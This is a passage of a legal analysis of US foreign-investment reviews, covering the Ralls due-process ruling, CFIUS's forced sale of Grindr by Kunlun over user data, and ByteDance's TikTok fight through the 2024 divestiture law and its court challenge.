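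The court then considered whether Ralls had a protected property interest. The Constitution protects property but does not define it, so courts usually look to state law. Under Oregon law, Ralls owned the four companies outright once the purchase closed. The government argued that the possibility of a presidential order made this ownership too uncertain to protect. The court replied that nothing in Oregon law made the ownership conditional, and that the federal government can't avoid due process by announcing in advance that it may take property.

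The government relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about a company that had obtained a court's hold on Iranian assets in the United States. That hold depended on a federal license that the government could revoke at any time. Ralls needed no such license to own its companies, so the court found the comparison unconvincing.

Ralls also had not given up its rights by failing to file before closing. The lower court had relied on cases in which people declined to use a procedure and then complained that it was inadequate. The D.C. Circuit explained that such people may lose the right to challenge the procedure, but not the property itself. The regulations also let a buyer file before or after closing, so Ralls was allowed to wait.

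The last issue was how much process Ralls should have received. Courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. The judges drew on their earlier cases about foreign groups that the State Department designates as terrorist organizations, which can lose access to American bank accounts. If even a small bank account entitled such a group to basic procedural protection, Ralls was entitled to it for interests worth a reported $6 million. Before the president prohibits a deal, the government must therefore:

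- tell the owner what official action it is considering;
- give the owner the unclassified evidence on which it relies;
- let the owner respond to that evidence.

Ralls had been able to speak to CFIUS, but it did not know the committee's concerns and could only guess which arguments would matter. The court found a clear constitutional violation, though it did not know whether a fairer procedure would have changed Obama's decision. It added that the president need not hold a separate hearing if CFIUS provides these protections during its review. The same requirements came up again in 2026 in the litigation over Jupiter Systems.

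### What the ruling left to the president

The government does not have to disclose classified evidence, so in a case that rests almost entirely on intelligence reports, an owner may learn little more than Ralls did. The judges left the lower court to decide whether the government could also withhold some of the unclassified evidence under executive privilege, which protects some confidential deliberations within the executive branch. They did so because the government had raised that argument only at the oral hearing.

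Ralls did not ask the judges to decide whether it was a security threat, and they made clear that they would not have. The president could hear an owner's response, reject it, and issue the same order again. The ruling helps an owner who has held a business for years more than a buyer whose deal is still pending, because the court's reasoning depended on Ralls having already acquired the companies.

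The case did not settle what happens if an owner denies being a foreign person. Duan and Wu were Chinese nationals, so Ralls could not make that argument. The lower court had held that Section 721 barred the claim that Obama exceeded his statutory powers, and Ralls did not appeal that part of the ruling. A broad reading of that holding could make it hard for Americans to challenge orders that wrongly treat them as foreign.

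The appeals court's terrorism cases support the opposite view, because they let judges check whether an organization is foreign and whether it engages in terrorism, but not whether it threatens national security. An American owner could argue that courts should likewise check whether Section 721 applies to him before deferring to the president about the threat. The comparison is imperfect, because the terrorism statute expressly provides for judicial review. But the argument seems reasonable, since otherwise the president could remove the law's main limit by misapplying the law.

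The D.C. Circuit sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. It also revived the claims against CFIUS's interim orders. The lower court had dismissed those claims as moot because Obama's order replaced the interim orders. The appeals judges noted that interim orders last at most 90 days, so if challenges to them became moot whenever the president acted, no court could ever fully review them.

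Ralls had won the right to a fairer procedure, but it settled with the government in the fall of 2015 and did not keep the wind farms. The two sides did not publish the full terms, but Sany announced that Ralls could transfer the four projects to a third party.

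## 2016 to 2020: Grindr and the forced sales over personal data

Officials seem to have objected to the location of the Ralls wind farms. A few years later, CFIUS began making foreign owners sell companies because of the personal data those companies held on their users. The clearest example is Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay and bisexual men, which its Chinese owner agreed to sell in 2019.

### A purchase in two steps

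Joel Simkhai launched Grindr in 2009 and ran it from the Los Angeles area. In 2016 he sold a 61.53 percent stake to Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese online-games company. Caixin Global's *Kunlun Tech Networks on Global Stage With Buyout of U.S. Dating App* (2017) puts the price at about $93 million. In May 2017 Kunlun told the Shenzhen stock exchange that it would buy the remaining 38.47 percent for another $152 million. That purchase closed in January 2018, bringing the total Kunlun had paid to about $245 million, and Simkhai left. The later forced sale did not affect him because he had already sold by choice.

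The parties did not notify CFIUS of either purchase, and the law did not require them to. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS stonewalls Chinese investor, unwinds gay dating app investment* (2019) argues that this decision hurt Kunlun, because CFIUS would probably have cleared the deal on condition that Kunlun protected users' data, and Kunlun would then have had a safe harbor.

### The data and the blackmail theory

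Grindr had a reported 27 million users and collected their login details, device identifiers and last known locations. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses CFIUS and the Unwinding of Kunlun's Acquisition of Grindr*, many also entered their ethnicity, relationship status, HIV status and the date of their last HIV test. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb suggests there that CFIUS may have been thinking of users who worked for the armed forces or intelligence agencies and were vulnerable to blackmail.

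The theory, which CFIUS has never confirmed, is that a foreign intelligence service with access to the database could look for phones that regularly appeared at a military base or a government office. It could then read the owners' messages and health details, and threaten to expose anyone who wanted to keep them private. Other stolen data would make this easier. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check files on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, warned that China could combine data sets like these into detailed profiles of Americans.

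CFIUS had already applied similar reasoning to a pending deal. Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, gave up trying to buy MoneyGram in January 2018 because it could not get the committee's approval. MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, did a lot of business on and around military bases.

Staff in China soon had access to Grindr's data. Kunlun's chairman, Zhou Yahui, became interim chief executive after the second purchase and merged some of Grindr's operations with those in Beijing. BuzzFeed News reported that Grindr laid off most of its 30 engineers in Los Angeles and moved its main engineering work to Beijing. *Grindr's owner gave staff access to sensitive user data*, an Engadget article, cites Reuters sources who said that engineers there could use the database for several months, though there was no evidence that the company had misused it.

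CFIUS did not need such evidence. Boing Boing's *The Chinese company that bought Grindr wasn't supposed to let Chinese engineers* (2019) quotes a remark to Reuters by Rod Hunter, a lawyer who managed the committee's reviews under President George W. Bush. He said the committee assumes that Chinese intelligence agencies could readily obtain whatever data private Chinese companies hold. On that assumption, it makes little difference whether Kunlun's managers meant any harm.

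### CFIUS intervenes before a share listing

The CFIUS investigation began in earnest after Kunlun took full ownership in January 2018. That July, while it was under way, Grindr's technology chief, Scott Chen, emailed subordinates about working with a researcher at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention on HIV data. In the emails, which BuzzFeed News obtained, he said Grindr was interested in a relationship with the Chinese government. Grindr called this a very preliminary internal discussion and said it had never engaged a researcher with ties to that government.

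In August 2018 Kunlun announced it would list Grindr on a stock exchange, and Grindr hoped to complete the listing within 90 days. Meanwhile, CFIUS ordered Grindr to cut off the Beijing staff's access to its databases by September. Grindr told its American employees to stop communicating with their colleagues in Beijing, and outside auditors questioned some of them about data security. In February 2019 Grindr closed the Beijing office.

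These steps did not satisfy CFIUS, which told Kunlun in March 2019 that its ownership of Grindr was itself a national-security risk. Kunlun decided to auction Grindr rather than list it, because a listing would have kept the company under Kunlun's control for longer, according to the Reuters report that Bear World Magazine quotes.

On May 9, 2019, Kunlun signed an agreement with the Treasury and the Justice Department. Lin, in *Grindr's Chinese owner reaches a deal with the US government*, takes its terms from Kunlun's filing to the Shenzhen exchange:

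- Kunlun could not access sensitive data about Grindr's users or transfer it to China.
- Grindr had to stop operating in China and keep its headquarters in the United States.
- CFIUS would appoint three members of Grindr's board.
- Kunlun had to sell its entire stake by the end of June 2020.
- If it missed this deadline, it had to sign Grindr over to a trustee, who would oversee the sale.

Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr before the case reached the president, who alone can order a sale, though news reports often say that CFIUS ordered it. The trustee clause also let the government take control of the sale away from Kunlun if Kunlun delayed, probably without going to court. Until the sale, Kunlun still owned Grindr but had lost much of its control over it.

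### What Kunlun gained from the sale

In March 2020 Kunlun announced that it would sell its stake, by then 98.59 percent, to an investor group called San Vicente Acquisition for $608.5 million (Gadgets 360, *Grindr's Chinese Owner Says to Sell Dating App for $608 Million*, 2020). CFIUS approved the sale at the end of May. South China Morning Post's *China's Kunlun says US approves sale of Grindr to investor group* then gave the price as $620 million. The sale closed in June, shortly before the deadline.

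Dividing each price by the size of the stake gives a rough value for the whole company at each stage.

| Transaction | Stake | Price | Implied value of all of Grindr |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase, 2016 | 61.53% | $93 million | $151 million |
| Second purchase, agreed 2017 | 38.47% | $152 million | $395 million |
| Forced sale, 2020 | 98.59% | $608.5 million | $617 million |

The forced sale was very profitable for Kunlun, which sold Grindr for about two and a half times what it had paid, a gain of roughly $363 million before taxes and other costs. Xu (2020), in *Grindr's Chinese Owner to Turn USD360 Million Profit*, gives almost the same figure. Pandaily's *China's Kunlun Announces Sale of Gay Dating App Grindr* reports that Kunlun announced it expected investment income of about 3.16 billion yuan over four years, or about $456 million at the exchange rate implied by the sale price.

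Kunlun might have made more without the deadline. A source told Reuters that Zhou had hoped to list Grindr at $800 million to $1 billion. The sale price was 23 percent below the low end of that range and 38 percent below the high end. But the range was Zhou's hope rather than an offer, and stock markets fell sharply in the month Kunlun announced the sale.

In May 2022 the new owners agreed to list Grindr by merging it with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that raises money to merge with a private business. Axios' *Grindr finds its Wall Street match* (2022) reported an enterprise value of $2.1 billion, more than three times the value implied by the 2020 sale. That comparison probably exaggerates what Kunlun lost by selling in 2020, because enterprise value includes debt and the business had since grown. Grindr's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*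 (2023) shows that revenue in the first nine months of 2022 was 39 percent higher than a year earlier. In January 2023 the shares were trading at $5.20, about half the $10 at which the SPAC had first sold its units.

According to the same filing, the buyers still owed Kunlun $230 million after the sale closed. They paid $75 million in mid-2022 and the rest that November, when the merger went through. Deferring payment may have helped Kunlun get a good price, since the buyers could offer more than they were able to pay at once. But it also left Kunlun, which had to give up Grindr because of its supposed influence, as a major creditor of the new owners for more than two years.

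### Who were the new owners?

A forced sale does little for security if the new owner depends on the old one. Soon after CFIUS approved San Vicente, Reuters investigated the group in a report carried by Malay Mail (2020). The report focused on Ding'an Fei, who had advised Kunlun on buying Grindr, served on Grindr's board, and then advised Zhou on selling the company. Fundraising documents also named Fei as a senior executive of Duo Capital, an investment manager that had set up a fund to buy Grindr. Two other members of Duo's senior team, James Lu and Raymond Zage, became main owners of San Vicente, but Fei did not join the group.

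Kunlun had also agreed to let San Vicente defer more than 40 percent of the price for up to three years. Sources told Reuters that at least two rival bidders did not get this offer. Nicholas Klein, a lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS reviews, said he was surprised that the committee had approved the sale, because such ties might let Kunlun keep some control. He added that Kunlun might have given CFIUS undisclosed assurances. Grindr said the buyers had won an extensive and unbiased bidding process.

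In 2021 Reuters obtained some of the written answers that Kunlun and San Vicente had given CFIUS. According to its report in Rappler, CFIUS had asked whether the Fei at Lu's fund was the same person who received notices for Kunlun. The parties replied on March 27, 2020, that nobody who worked for or represented Kunlun had ever held a position with the fund. They also said that Fei and the investors had never done business together in a personal capacity before the deal.

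Other documents contradicted these answers. Four fundraising documents gave Fei roles in Lu's effort to buy Grindr, including contact person, outside adviser and co-leader. Fei had also sat on the board of a Hong Kong restaurant company while Lu was its chief executive. The résumé that the parties gave CFIUS for Lu left out some of his business in China, including his position as chairman of an investment firm majority-owned by a local government.

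San Vicente's spokesman said that CFIUS had a complete and accurate account of Lu's relationship with Fei and his activities in China before it approved the sale. Lu had earlier told AVCJ, in *Tiga SPAC to merge with San Vicente-owned Grindr*, that CFIUS "left no stone unturned" in six months of questions, and that all the controlling voters were Americans who held or had held security clearances. Reuters could not determine whether the parties later corrected their answers, or whether CFIUS knew about the discrepancies when it approved the sale.

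The documents do not prove that Kunlun kept any influence over Grindr, but they show how much CFIUS relies on what the buyer and seller tell it, even though both want its approval. The committee asked the right question about Fei but may have received a false answer. False statements can lead to civil penalties or criminal charges, but lawyers told Reuters they knew of no public example of CFIUS reopening a case because of them. Reopening this one would also have been awkward, because the government would have had to find a third owner for a company it had just made Kunlun sell.

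CFIUS was vetting a group that described itself as entirely American. Section 721 does not normally let the committee review an American buyer, but the forced sale let it do so here, presumably because Kunlun's agreement made the sale subject to the committee's approval. A forced sale can therefore give the government a say in which Americans may buy a company, but it does not let the government remove an American who already owns one.

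Later changes in ownership can raise the same questions. Zage controlled the Singapore-based SPAC that merged with Grindr. Cyprus Mail's *Dating app Grindr to go public in $2.1 bln SPAC deal* (2022) reported that the parties expected they might need CFIUS clearance for the merger. In January 2023, Zage and Lu together held about 72.8 percent of the listed company.

Kunlun still had a financial connection to Grindr after the last payment. In 2021 Norway's data-protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner, about $6.5 million, for sharing users' data with advertisers. Grindr's *Commitments and Contingencies* describes an escrow agreement with a Kunlun company, signed in November 2022, that gives Grindr access to $6.5 million to cover the fine. This connection was much smaller than the deferred payment and gave Kunlun no obvious influence over the app.

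### What the 2018 reform added

Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in August 2018, while CFIUS was investigating Grindr. Section 721 already allowed the committee to act against Kunlun, because Kunlun had bought control of an American business. FIRRMA mattered more for smaller investments.

Before FIRRMA, CFIUS generally could not review a foreign investment that did not bring control. The law let it review even very small stakes in companies with sensitive personal data, but only if the investor also gained certain rights, such as an observer on the board or a say in how the company uses, protects or releases the data. A foreign fund that buys 3 percent of a dating app could therefore come under review if it also gets a board observer.

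Under Treasury regulations that took effect in February 2020, the data that count are identifiable information of particular kinds, including health, location, financial and private-message data. They generally count only if the business holds them on more than one million people, plans to collect data on that many as part of its main products, or aims its products at national-security agencies or their staff. Identifiable genetic test results count regardless of how many people were tested. The data held by an app like Grindr easily fit this definition.

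FIRRMA also directed CFIUS to consider whether a deal would expose Americans' sensitive data to a foreign government or person who might exploit it. Morrison Foerster describes this as an independent factor in judging security risk. The act also provided for filing fees and more staff, partly so that the committee could find unreported deals. Under the reform, the government can make a foreign minority investor in a founder's company sell, but the reform does not subject an American founder's own shares to review.

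### PatientsLikeMe and StayNTouch

CFIUS intervened in another data company at about the same time. PatientsLikeMe, in Massachusetts, ran an online network where people with serious illnesses shared details of their symptoms and treatments. The Chinese health-data company iCarbonX had bought a majority stake in 2017 as part of an investment of more than $100 million. By April 2019 CFIUS was forcing it to sell that stake. UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, bought PatientsLikeMe in June. UnitedHealth did not disclose the price, so iCarbonX's gain or loss cannot be calculated. As with Grindr, the president issued no order.

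President Trump did order the sale of StayNTouch, which makes software for managing hotels. Beijing Shiji, a Chinese supplier of hotel technology, had bought it in 2018. On March 6, 2020, the day Kunlun announced the Grindr sale, Trump gave Shiji 120 days to sell and barred it from using StayNTouch to access hotel guests' data. MCR, an American hotel company, bought StayNTouch later that year.

Like Obama's order against Ralls, Trump's order let CFIUS consider a prospective buyer's ties to the seller, but it did not automatically exclude a buyer that had them. San Vicente would have had difficulty passing a stricter test, since it owed Kunlun more than a third of the purchase price.

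### Why the evidence stayed secret

CFIUS never published its reasons for making Kunlun sell Grindr. Morris (2019) wrote in *After Being Declared a National Security Risk, Grindr Must Find New Owners* that CFIUS's concerns remained unclear even after Kunlun had signed the agreement. Cleary Gottlieb could not tell whether CFIUS was reacting to Kunlun's first purchase or to its takeover of daily management two years later. Most of what the public knows comes from Reuters' anonymous sources and former employees.

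This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the sale was necessary. By March 2019 Grindr had cut off the Beijing engineers and closed their office, and there was no public evidence that anyone had misused the data. If Clifford Chance is right that similar safeguards would probably have been enough in 2016, the government should be able to explain why they were no longer enough in 2019. It may have lost trust in Kunlun after the engineers gained access to the database, or it may have become less willing to accept Chinese owners. Other companies would need to know the reason to decide what to offer CFIUS.

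The government has serious reasons for secrecy. Companies would be less open with CFIUS if competitors could read their filings. Publishing intelligence about Chinese spying may reveal how American agencies obtained it. In Grindr's case, a detailed account of the risk could have shown foreign spies which officials to look for, or exposed the sexuality or HIV status of the people CFIUS was trying to protect.

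These reasons justify withholding names, sources and technical details, but they are less convincing as reasons for giving no public explanation. The StayNTouch order restricted access to guest data, which showed what worried the government without revealing the intelligence behind the order. CFIUS could have published a similarly general statement about Grindr after the sale had removed the immediate risk, with Kunlun's consent if necessary.

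The known facts make the committee's decision understandable, since Kunlun had already given engineers in Beijing access to private messages and HIV data. It is less clear whether a sale was the only way to deal with this risk. A sale also did not address Grindr's own sharing of data with other companies. BuzzFeed News had reported in April 2018 that this data included users' HIV status and location, and the sharing could have continued under an American owner.

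Kunlun might have learned more if it had refused to sign. Under the *Ralls* ruling, the government would have had to show it the unclassified evidence before the president prohibited the deal. But Kunlun would have risked a public order and a shorter deadline. By signing, it got more than a year to find a buyer.

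## 2017 to April 2024: TikTok, from a presidential order to an Act of Congress

Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr and made a profit, but ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok, resisted a sale. In August 2020, President Trump ordered it to sell TikTok's American business, but it still owned that business when Congress passed a law against it in April 2024. One weakness of the order was that ByteDance had built most of TikTok itself, whereas Kunlun had bought Grindr.

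### The Musical.ly purchase

Yiming Zhang, a Chinese national, founded ByteDance in 2012. The company launched TikTok in more than 150 countries, including the United States, in May 2017. That November it bought Musical.ly, an app for short music videos. Musical.ly had founders from China and a head office in Shanghai, but its small American business was enough for Section 721 to apply to the sale.

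If ByteDance had only launched TikTok and never bought Musical.ly, CFIUS would probably have had no deal to review, because founding a new American business is not an acquisition. The purchase was therefore the committee's only clear route to TikTok, and it was a narrow one. In a petition to the D.C. Circuit, TikTok (2020) and its parent company described how little they had taken over:

- Musical.ly had nearly 300 employees, of whom 20 worked in the United States, and none of those 20 were responsible for developing the product.
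- It had about 9.9 million monthly users in the United States. By late 2020, TikTok had 98 million, and only 3.2 million of them had used Musical.ly at the time of the purchase.
- ByteDance judged Musical.ly's software inferior to its own and began to abandon it in February 2018. It kept the users and some music licenses, and withdrew the app that August.

These figures come from a company fighting an order to sell, but there is no doubt that TikTok and its recommendation system, which chooses the videos each user sees, existed before the purchase.

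The parties did not notify CFIUS. According to the petition, they saw no reason to, because one Chinese company was buying another and the product was a music-video app. CFIUS sent its first questions in October 2019, almost two years after the purchase, and ByteDance filed a formal notice at the committee's request in May 2020. The review began on June 16. About three weeks later, Treasury officials told ByteDance that it would have to propose a divestiture.

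ByteDance offered two sets of security measures instead and submitted a letter of intent with Microsoft about a possible deal. CFIUS opened an investigation on July 30 and told ByteDance a few hours later that its proposals were inadequate. By August 1 it had referred the case to the president. The committee's recommendation was unanimous, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020).

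### The order to sell

Trump issued two orders against ByteDance that August, under different statutes. The first, on August 6, used IEEPA to stop other companies from doing business with ByteDance, which would have shut TikTok down in the United States. The second, on August 14, used Section 721 to order ByteDance to sell. The orders had different legal weaknesses, and courts blocked only the first.

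The order to sell, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (2020), prohibited the 2017 purchase and gave ByteDance 90 days to dispose of all property, "wherever located", that supported TikTok in the United States, and all data obtained from American users of TikTok or Musical.ly. CFIUS could object to any buyer, and ByteDance had to report its progress every week. The order also applied to ByteDance's Chinese shareholders, presumably including Zhang, who would have had to give up his interest in the American business but could have kept his shares in ByteDance.

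Trump connected TikTok to the purchase of Musical.ly in one sentence, which said ByteDance had merged the two apps into "a single integrated social media application". ByteDance argued that this was not enough. CFIUS had defined the covered transaction as the purchase of Musical.ly's American business, so in ByteDance's view the president could not make it sell property it had not acquired in that deal, or act on risks the deal had not created.

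The government had reason to worry that, under ByteDance's reading, a foreign buyer could avoid the law by merging an American company into its own product until nothing separate remained to sell. But ByteDance's concern was also reasonable, because under the president's reading one small purchase could lead to the forced sale of a much larger business that the buyer had built itself. The text of Section 721 seems to favor ByteDance on the technology, some of which had never been in the United States. The government had a stronger case on the former Musical.ly users and their data, but selling those alone would have done little to reduce the risk.

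ByteDance also said that CFIUS had denied it the fair procedure that *Ralls* requires, because the committee referred the case a day after rejecting the company's proposals. This argument looks weaker, because ByteDance sent a written response to the committee's findings on August 7, a week before Trump signed the order. Its other claims were that CFIUS had not adequately explained its decision and that a forced sale without fair compensation would be an unlawful taking.

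No court decided any of this. ByteDance filed its petition on November 10, two days before the deadline to sell, and CFIUS then extended the deadline, first to November 27 and later to December 4. In February 2021, after President Biden took office, the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold at both sides' request so that they could negotiate.

### Why the courts blocked the ban

The IEEPA order rested on a national emergency that Trump had declared in 2019 over foreign technology. Trump (2020), in *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok*, gave two main reasons for the order: the Chinese Communist Party might use the app's data to track federal employees and collect material for blackmail, and might use the app to censor videos or spread disinformation. He told the secretary of commerce to list the dealings with ByteDance that would become illegal.

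The secretary listed five prohibitions. App stores would have to stop offering TikTok and its updates on September 27. From November 12, American companies could no longer host the app, deliver its content or carry its internet traffic under contract, and nobody could use its code in other software in the country.

But two of IEEPA's exceptions closely fit a video app. The first, from 1977, bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The second bars him from restricting the import or export of informational materials, such as films, photographs and news feeds. Congress added it in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries.

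The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* on September 27, 2020, hours before it was due to start. The government said it was regulating only dealings between businesses. Judge Carl Nichols answered that the ban was meant to reduce the number of Americans on TikTok, eventually to zero, and so at least indirectly regulated the videos they exchanged with people abroad.

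Three TikTok users won a broader injunction on October 30 in *Marland v. Trump*. Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all five prohibitions. She looked at their effect and found that TikTok would no longer work as a place to exchange informational materials (ASIL Insights, 2021).

Nichols also blocked all five on December 7, but he looked at the government's aims rather than the effect. In his second opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he reasoned that the government might be able to shut down the *New York Times*, for example, for smuggling drugs along with its papers, but it could not use IEEPA to shut it down to stop the news, even by cutting off its ink and paper. The TikTok ban fell within the exceptions because its stated aims were to keep Americans' data, including their text and videos, from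 reaching China and to keep Chinese propaganda out of the United States.

The government also argued that communications on TikTok transferred something of value, because TikTok profited from carrying them. Nichols pointed out that telephone companies and postal services also profit from carrying messages, and that Congress had explicitly protected those messages.

Nichols also objected that the commerce secretary had not considered banning TikTok only if the ordered sale failed. The secretary's own memorandum said that TikTok was an unacceptable risk unless ByteDance gave it up completely, but the government conceded that the November prohibitions would have taken effect even if ByteDance had sold. Nichols found that this likely made the ban arbitrary, and therefore unlawful under the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions.

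All three injunctions were preliminary, so the judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win. Biden revoked the IEEPA order in June 2021, before an appeals court had ruled, but he kept the order to sell.

### Project Texas

ByteDance had been trying to avoid a full sale since the summer of 2020. That September Trump gave his "blessing" to a proposal from the company. Its last offer that year was to put American user data and content moderation into a new company that Oracle, Walmart and ByteDance's existing American investors would own. According to TikTok, Trump had also said he might approve a deal with an American buyer if the government received a "substantial portion" of the price. Section 721 does not mention such a payment.

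Under Biden, the two sides negotiated a mitigation agreement based on a plan known as Project Texas, which would have left ByteDance as the owner. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) describes the final draft, which TikTok submitted in August 2022:

- A new American subsidiary would protect user data and oversee the platform's security, and the government would have to approve its key managers.
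- ByteDance could see names, passwords and other protected data only under limited-access rules. It could still receive public posts, data that users had agreed to share, and some technical data, including encrypted phone numbers.
- Oracle would store the data in the United States and inspect the source code, including the recommendation system.
- The government could order TikTok to suspend the platform in certain circumstances, for instance if the company used code that Oracle had not reviewed.

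By TikTok's count, the negotiations included at least 14 meetings or calls. The government rejected the plan mainly because some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance's executives could still have directed the American business. Officials doubted that Oracle could review the code well enough. They thought China might influence users through the platform's commercial features even if Oracle could check every line. They also believed the plan would let the government suspend the platform in too few situations.

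Above all, they did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and did not think they could tell if it broke them. Further changes to the draft could not easily have met this objection. The objection was partly a prediction, since the government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. But officials said ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at the Chinese government's request, and TikTok did not directly deny it.

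One of TikTok's own witnesses also helped the government by saying that under the plan ByteDance would remain "completely in control of developing the Source Code", so Oracle would have been checking software that engineers in China continued to write. The government accepted that the plan would have reduced the risk, but the plan depended on constant supervision of an owner that officials did not trust. TikTok voluntarily carried out parts of the plan.

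ByteDance could argue that the order to sell went beyond the Musical.ly purchase, and two courts had found the emergency power under IEEPA unsuitable. A new statute could avoid both problems because it would not need a past transaction or be subject to IEEPA's exceptions. It would still have to comply with the Constitution, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court held that the statute Congress passed did not violate the First Amendment.

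### Which companies the TikTok law covers

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on April 24, 2024, as part of a larger spending package. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reprints the Act's text. The law applies to any "foreign adversary controlled application", which can be a website or an app. An application can meet this definition in two ways.

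Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the definition, which also covers their subsidiaries and successors that a foreign adversary controls, and any entity that these companies own or control. The president did not have to find that any of them was dangerous.

For any other company, the president must determine that it presents a significant threat to national security. He must first publish a notice and, at least 30 days before the determination, send Congress a public report. The report must describe the threat and the assets the owner would have to sell, and include a classified annex. By December 2024, no president had used this procedure.

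It can be used only against a company that runs a service on which people create accounts and share content with other users. The service must also have had more than a million monthly users in at least two of the previous three months. A company is exempt if it operates an application whose main purpose is to let people post product, business or travel reviews. TikTok argued that this exemption was a huge loophole. The text exempts the whole company rather than just the review app, so a social network might try to escape the law by launching a review app. The court did not decide what the exemption means.

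The company must also be "controlled by a foreign adversary". The adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a company meets the definition in any of three cases:

1. It is "a foreign person" that has its home, headquarters or main place of business in one of these countries, or "is organized under the laws of" one.
2. Foreign persons of that kind, alone or in combination, "directly or indirectly own at least a 20 percent stake" in it.
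3. It is "a person subject to the direction or control of" such a foreign person, or of an entity in which such foreign persons own at least 20 percent.

The first part depends on where a company or person is based, rather than on nationality as in Section 721. So a Chinese citizen who has settled permanently in California does not obviously count, although the law never defines "foreign person".

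Under the second part, ownership alone is enough. Suppose three unrelated investment funds in Beijing each own 7 percent of a social network, and its American founder owns the other 79 percent and makes every decision. The law treats the network as controlled by a foreign adversary because the funds together own 21 percent. CFIUS would instead ask what rights came with the shares, and might well find that none of the funds controlled the network.

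The third part does not require foreign ownership. The first part applies to a "foreign person", but the third applies to "a person" and does not exempt US citizens or companies they own. An American company could therefore meet the definition if it took instructions from a company in China, for example under a contract.

The law is less clear about cases where only the owner takes instructions. The definition applies to a "covered company or other entity", so the government would have to show that the company itself was subject to foreign direction, presumably because its owner passed the instructions on. The second part includes indirect ownership, but the third does not mention indirect control. The law does not define how much influence amounts to "direction". Ordinary business with China, or sympathy for its government, should not be enough, because neither means that somebody in China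 can tell the company what to do.

### How the law makes an owner sell

The law prohibits other companies from helping to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States, whether through an app store or by hosting it. It does not order anyone to sell. ByteDance could keep all its shares in TikTok without breaking the prohibition, but it would lose most of its access to American users. The 2020 ban had also targeted app stores and hosting companies.

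The prohibition does not apply if the owner completes a "qualified divestiture", and it ends if the owner completes one later. The president must determine, through an interagency process, that the deal meets two conditions. First, a foreign adversary must no longer control the application, so, among other things, owners based in the four countries must together hold less than 20 percent. Second, the deal must rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The second condition was disputed when ByteDance later moved the American business into a joint venture.

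For TikTok, the prohibition was to begin 270 days after Biden signed the law, on January 19, 2025. For any other company, the 270 days would run from the president's determination. He can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certifies to Congress that:

- someone has identified a path to a qualified divestiture;
- there is evidence of significant progress toward it;
- binding legal agreements are in place to complete it within the extension.

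TikTok argued that 270 days was too short to separate its American business from ByteDance's software and staff, and the government did not rebut this. But a late sale ends the prohibition, so an owner that misses the deadline can still return to the American market.

The penalties fall mainly on the app stores and hosting companies. A company that breaks the prohibition can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the application as a result. TikTok had about 170 million monthly users in the United States, so the theoretical maximum was about $850 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) quotes a senator who warned of "hundreds of billions of dollars of ruinous liability". App stores and hosting companies had no stake in TikTok that justified such a risk, so they had a strong reason to drop it even if its owner wanted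 to fight.

The owner's one direct duty is to give American users a copy of their account data, if they ask for it, before the prohibition begins. The penalty for failing to do so is up to $500 per affected user. The attorney general can sue to enforce this duty or the prohibition, but cannot use the law against individual users.

Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to the law or to a decision under it. Challengers had 165 days to contest the law and have 90 days to contest a later decision. If a court struck down the part that names ByteDance and TikTok, the president could still designate them through the general procedure.

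Unlike Section 721, the law does not bar courts from reviewing the president's findings. Judges would probably defer to him on whether a company threatens national security. But an American company that he designated under the third part of the definition could ask a court to decide whether anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea directed it.

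## May 2024 to 2026: the courts uphold the TikTok law and the president delays it

ByteDance and TikTok challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit in May 2024, within weeks of Biden signing it. Eight TikTok creators and a group called Based Politics filed their own petitions. The challengers argued mainly that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. TikTok also argued that the law denied it equal protection, punished it without a trial, and took its property without compensation.

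On December 6, 2024, the D.C. Circuit rejected all of these claims. It considered only the provisions that name ByteDance and TikTok, because no president had yet used the general procedure against another company. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the free-speech claim, so the D.C. Circuit is the only court that has ruled on the others.

### Free speech in the D.C. Circuit

Courts usually apply one of two tests to a law that burdens speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies to laws that target speech because of its content, the interest must be compelling, and the government loses if a less restrictive measure would work as well, or almost as well.

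The government argued that neither test applied, because the law regulated who owned TikTok, not what anyone said on it. It cited a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court let officials use a general public-health law against an adult bookstore where prostitution took place. The D.C. Circuit found the comparison unconvincing because the health law had not singled out booksellers, whereas this law named TikTok, and choosing which videos to show people is a form of speech. The government also argued that TikTok had no First Amendment rights because a foreign company owned it. But TikTok Inc. is a California corporation, and the government had not asked the judges to ignore the legal separation between it and its parent.

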